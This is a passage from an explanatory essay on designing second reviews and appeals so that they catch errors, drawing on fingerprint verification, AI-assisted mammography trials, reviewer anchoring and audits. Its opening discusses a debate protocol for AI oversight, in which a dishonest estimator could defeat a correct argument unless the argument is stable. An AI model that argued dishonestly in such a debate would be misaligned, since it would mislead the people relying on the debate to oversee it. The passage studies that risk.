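Under these rules, the honest estimator no longer has to find the flaw. She can give each of the 1,000 claims about the bridge a 99.5% chance of being true. If the claims are independent and the bridge needs all of them to be true, the chance that all are true is below 1%, which fits her view that the design is unsafe. To win, the prover has to show that one of her estimates is badly wrong. Most of the claims are true, so he can show that many of her estimates are half a percentage point too low, but errors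 that small gain him very little.

A dishonest estimator could use the same defence against an honest prover with a safe bridge. Even if all 1,000 claims were true, the estimator could give each one a probability of 99.5% and reject the design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. An engineer might meet this requirement by building in safety margins, so that the bridge would stand even if several claims were false. To reject that design, the estimator would have to give some claims much lower probabilities, and the prover could challenge those.

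The method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, but a correct argument may fail too. The review's catch rate would hold, but its false-reversal rate would no longer be controlled. For example, a long proof in which every step matters could be correct and still fail, unless the debaters can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

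## How should a second review be set up so that it catches errors?

In most debates and many appeals, reviewers know earlier reviewers' verdicts before they reach their own. This can keep an error in place even when every reviewer is honest and careful and reasons correctly.

### How a chain of careful reviewers goes wrong

Suppose several reviewers decide in turn whether a platform was right to remove a post. Before anyone looks, the removal is as likely to be right as wrong. Each reviewer studies the post and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

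The first reviewer thinks the removal was right and upholds it. The second thinks so too and also upholds it. (If he had disagreed, the evidence would have been tied, and we can assume he would have trusted his own impression.) The third reviewer can therefore infer that both of the others favoured removal. Her own impression is that the post should go back up. Each impression changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so with two for removal and one against, the odds that the removal was right are

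(7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3

which is a 70% chance. She should uphold the removal against her own evidence. The fourth reviewer knows that she would have upheld it whatever she thought, so her verdict tells him nothing, and he faces the same choice as she did. So does the hundredth. Economists call this an information cascade.

The first two reviewers agree on the right verdict 49% of the time and on the wrong one 9% of the time. If they disagree, their impressions cancel out and the next two start over. A long chain therefore settles on the right verdict in 49 of every 58 cases, or about 84%. Nine reviewers who voted without seeing one another's verdicts would be right 90% of the time. The chain does worse if the second reviewer defers to the first verdict whenever his own impression conflicts with it. He then always agrees with the first reviewer, and the chain is right only 70% of the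 time, however long it gets.

A reviewer can break the cascade if her own evidence is right more than about 84% of the time, because it then outweighs the first two impressions. The reviewers could also avoid the cascade by passing on their evidence as well as their verdicts, so that the third reviewer could weigh all of it.

### Blind checks of fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a known person's print and decide whether they match. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), an FBI-sponsored study, tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. About 23 examiners judged each pair separately, so their answers show what a blind second examiner would have decided.

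The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people. No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind check would probably have exposed all six.

Wrong exclusions, in which an examiner rules out the true source, were much more common than false matches and more likely to recur. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of same-finger pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, two examiners would both have excluded the same pair about 0.3% of the time. The researchers estimated the actual rate at 0.85%, so a second examiner would repeat roughly 16% of the first one's wrong exclusions. A newer study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), similarly found that a second examiner repeated 15% of wrong exclusions and none of the false matches.

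Several checks failed to catch the FBI's best-known fingerprint error, and none of them was blind. In March 2004 an FBI examiner matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match. Their unit chief agreed, as did a court-appointed expert selected by Mayfield's own lawyers. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew the match.

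An investigation by the inspector general of the US Department of Justice, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, did not find enough evidence to call these checks rubber stamps. The verifier waited for the original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion. The investigators also thought it significant that the outside expert had made the same mistake. His mistake is weaker evidence than it seems, because he knew the FBI's conclusion and later described his mind shifting towards agreement with it. The unit chief admitted that his respect for the first two examiners had biased his own review.

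A blind examiner might have made the same mistake. The FBI's computer had searched the prints of more than 47 million people for those most like the crime-scene print, and up to ten of that print's features were consistent with both Mayfield's finger and the finger that actually left it.

The unit's record is more troubling than the single error. The chief had not had to settle any dispute between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although the unit had made thousands of matches. When Ulery and colleagues compared separate conclusions about prints from the same finger, 7.7% contradicted each other. Their study deliberately used difficult pairs of prints, and FBI examiners may have been cautious because they expected a check. Even so, the absence of disputes is hard to explain if the verifiers felt free to disagree.

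Knowing an earlier verdict doesn't always stop people from disagreeing with it. In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) asked some fingerprint examiners to check matches they knew someone had already verified. The examiners still declined to confirm 82 of 85 wrong matches. But many of the original errors looked like clerical slips, which are easier to spot than errors caused by a misleading print.

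Firearms examiners seem more affected. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of real casework, found that the odds of disagreement were about five times higher in blind reviews than in ordinary ones. For example, if 2% of ordinary reviews led to a disagreement, about 9% of blind ones would. As Scurich and Albright (2026) note in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the extra disagreements may include false alarms as well as caught errors.

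### Two readings of every mammogram

Breast screening programmes in many countries include a blind second reading. In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently, and a consensus conference or an arbiter may then settle the case, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This requires many radiologists, who are in short supply. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

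The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual two radiologists or to a system in which software first scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see what the software had flagged. About 90% of the scans needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

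The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) with the detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
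| Cancers found later, before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The system with AI caught more cancers, raised no more false alarms and reduced the reading work by 44%. The detection rate may slightly overstate its benefit. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found afterwards, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced only years later or never caused harm.

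The radiologists in MASAI could see the software's assessment, and their results still improved. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, the radiologists and the AI read separately. Detection by one radiologist and the AI was at least as good as detection by two radiologists. Both trials added a reader that works differently from a radiologist, which may matter more than whether the radiologist sees the AI's assessment.

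### Do reviewers stick to their own first score?

Reviewers can also become attached to their first verdict. At many computer science conferences, authors can reply to their reviewers, who may then change their scores but seldom do. At one large conference in 2016, only 9.8% of reviews changed score after the discussion. Authors often complain that reviewers ignore good replies.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether anchoring was the cause. In the study, 108 researchers reviewed a fake paper whose main result was an animated chart. One group saw the chart frozen at a frame in which the paper's method barely beat the baseline. After this group had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault and showed them the full animation, in which the improvement was 20 times larger. A control group saw the full animation from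 the start.

The first group initially scored the paper's evaluation lower than the control group did. After the first group had seen the full chart and revised its scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. A test of this size could miss a small effect, but the results give no sign that reviewers cling to a first score when clear new evidence contradicts it. In contrast, most of the model graders tested earlier shifted their scores towards a number chosen at random.

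Real replies rarely resolve a criticism as clearly as a repaired chart does. Many authors instead dispute the reviewer's judgement or promise future work, so a reviewer who doesn't change the score may simply be unconvinced.

### Hiding the verdict but keeping the evidence

The fingerprint studies are good evidence for hiding the first verdict from the second examiner, but deleting it from the file may not be enough. If a laboratory sends only matches for checking, the second examiner knows that the first one found a match. Ulery and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in other conclusions. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 matches a month. Checking them takes 100 reviews, and adding an equal number of exclusions to disguise them brings the total to 200. The extra reviews will catch some wrong exclusions, but they also add to the laboratory's costs.

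The stronger objection is that blind review can discard useful work. The first moderator may have translated a caption or found the news report that a post quotes. A second reviewer who sees only the post and the rules has to repeat this work, and may not succeed. The reviewer could then reverse a correct decision because they know less than the moderator who made it.

A busy complaints desk has a legitimate reason to use reviews that aren't blind, although Scurich and Albright see none: a quick look at the first reviewer's reasoning may expose a glaring mistake. When the stakes justify a full second review, an operator can avoid most of the information loss from blinding by passing on the translation and the news report but withholding the verdict. The second reviewer records a decision, then reads the first reviewer's reasons and can change her mind. If they still disagree, a third person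 decides. This takes about as long as an ordinary blind review, plus the time to separate facts from conclusions.

After the Mayfield case, the FBI adopted a similar safeguard. Its examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see any print they will compare it with, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). In the Mayfield case, five of the 15 features that the first examiner had marked as matching did not exist on the true source's finger. Examiners had apparently read them into the blurred crime-scene print after seeing Mayfield's.

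### New evidence and a different reviewer

New evidence exposed the error that repeated checks of Mayfield's print had missed. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that they disagreed with the match, but the FBI laboratory restated its confidence without finding out why they disagreed. It withdrew the match only after the Spanish police had identified another man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the laboratory could examine his prints.

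An operator can gather new evidence by asking the user for context, ordering a test or looking up a source. Each of these takes time. Users who broke the rules can also invent a convincing explanation, so the reviewer needs some way to check what users say.

Changing the reviewer helps even without new evidence. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* retested examiners months after their first answers. The examiners repeated about 30% of their own wrong exclusions, whereas a different examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%. Part of the gain came from the worst examiners making a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be better. For the same reason, a random second reviewer would be a poor check on the best examiners.

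A fresh session gives a language model some of this distance from its earlier answer, but the model still has the same knowledge and gaps. A different kind of reviewer can offer more. In another part of ScreenTrustCAD, AI acted as a third reader, and scans it scored high enough went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement leads to more conferences, some of them about harmless scans.

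Even a different, blind reviewer can fail if the case itself is misleading. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 test in which about 19% of examiners' answers on three bullets were false matches. A second examiner with the same training would have had at least roughly a one-in-five chance of making the same mistake.

### Auditing the decisions nobody appealed

Appeals can't correct errors that nobody contests, which is why Hausman wanted random checks of immigration judges' decisions. These checks take up time that reviewers could spend on appeals, and most of the decisions checked will be right.

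Suppose a platform has 1,000 rejected appeals, of which 100 should have succeeded, and 100,000 removals that nobody appealed, of which 5,000 were wrong. It has time for 1,000 more reviews. Its reviewers catch 60% of errors in unappealed removals but only 20% in rejected appeals, because a similar reviewer has already missed the errors that remain. In both groups, they also reverse 1% of correct decisions.

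| Use of the 1,000 reviews | Errors fixed | Errors made | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat reviews of all 1,000 rejected appeals | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 500 repeat reviews and 500 random audits | 25 | 9 | 16 |

At the assumed rates, the split fixes slightly more cases. But using the whole budget for repeat reviews would fix more if they caught more than about 30% of the remaining errors.

The audit's main benefit is that it lets the platform estimate its total errors and look for common causes. Finding 15 errors among 500 random removals, or 3%, implies at least 3,000 errors among the 100,000, give or take about 1,500. If five of the 15 were copies of one picture that a moderator had banned by mistake, as happened with the Colombian cartoon, then roughly 1,000 removals probably had the same cause, and correcting a single entry would restore them all. Rejected appeals can also reveal such patterns,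 but only among users who complain.

Small audits miss rare problems. A fault that causes one in 1,000 removals would affect about 100 users here, but a sample of 500 removals would have only a 39% chance of including any of them. An operator that suspects a weakness should review the cases it may have affected. The DOJ's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* reports that, after the Mayfield error, the FBI re-examined earlier matches from computer searches and began reviewing the cases of prisoners facing execution.

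### Planting known errors

The audit in the example found 3% of removals to be wrong when the true figure was 5%, because the auditors missed 40% of the errors. The platform could correct for this by measuring what share of errors the auditors catch. It could slip removals it knows to be wrong into their queue. If they caught 60% of these, it would divide 3% by 0.6 and get 5%.

The Dutch police ran a similar test on a forensic laboratory, described by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*. The test used 21 cartridge-case comparisons, created in 2015 and 2016 and submitted as real cases. The examiners drew 53 conclusions, which the researchers could compare with the correct answers.

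Realistic tests are expensive to make, but an unrealistic test can be worse than none. Scurich and Albright note that firearms examiners' error rates on a widely used commercial test are usually 1% or less, and that the president of the company that makes it has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. The same company made the 2023 test with the 19% false-match rate. A platform that planted only obvious mistakes would similarly overestimate its reviewers' accuracy.

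Measuring reviewers' catch rate with planted errors would require a fair number of them. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. Each planted case also takes time that reviewers could have spent on a real one.

### Sending doubtful cases to a slower reviewer

MASAI shows how much work an operator can save by reviewing most cases once, quickly, and doubtful cases twice. But an error in a case that isn't marked as doubtful may get less attention than before.

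*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software on past Norwegian scans. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to only 45% of those that appeared between screenings, which were the hardest to see. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these harder cases would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 94% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but did no better on those that appeared between screenings.

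People can also sort cases by difficulty, though not perfectly. In Ulery and colleagues' study, examiners rated 13 of 450 wrong exclusions "very easy" or "obvious". An operator can guard against such errors by sending a small random share of the easy cases to the slower reviewer too.

### When to stop

If losers can keep appealing and any reversal is final, each new round can correct some of the remaining wrong verdicts but also overturn some of the right ones. In the earlier example, the hasty reviewer corrected 50 of 100 wrong verdicts and overturned 45 of 900 right ones. If all the losers appeal again, she reviews the remaining 50 wrong verdicts and 855 right ones. At the same rates, she corrects 25 errors but makes about 43 new ones, so the platform should stop after one round.

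The careful reviewer, who overturns only 0.5% of correct verdicts, could do more rounds. Her fourth round would fix about six errors and introduce four, but her fifth would fix three and introduce four. Errors that survive one round are usually harder to catch in the next, so even she should probably stop sooner than these figures suggest.

The operator should set the limit on the number of reviews in advance, from measured rates. Otherwise a persistent user, or a manager who dislikes a verdict, can keep asking until some reviewer happens to reverse it. A fixed limit leaves the remaining errors in place, so the rule needs an exception for new evidence. Daoud's fingerprints, for example, justified a fresh examination however many people had already confirmed the match with Mayfield.
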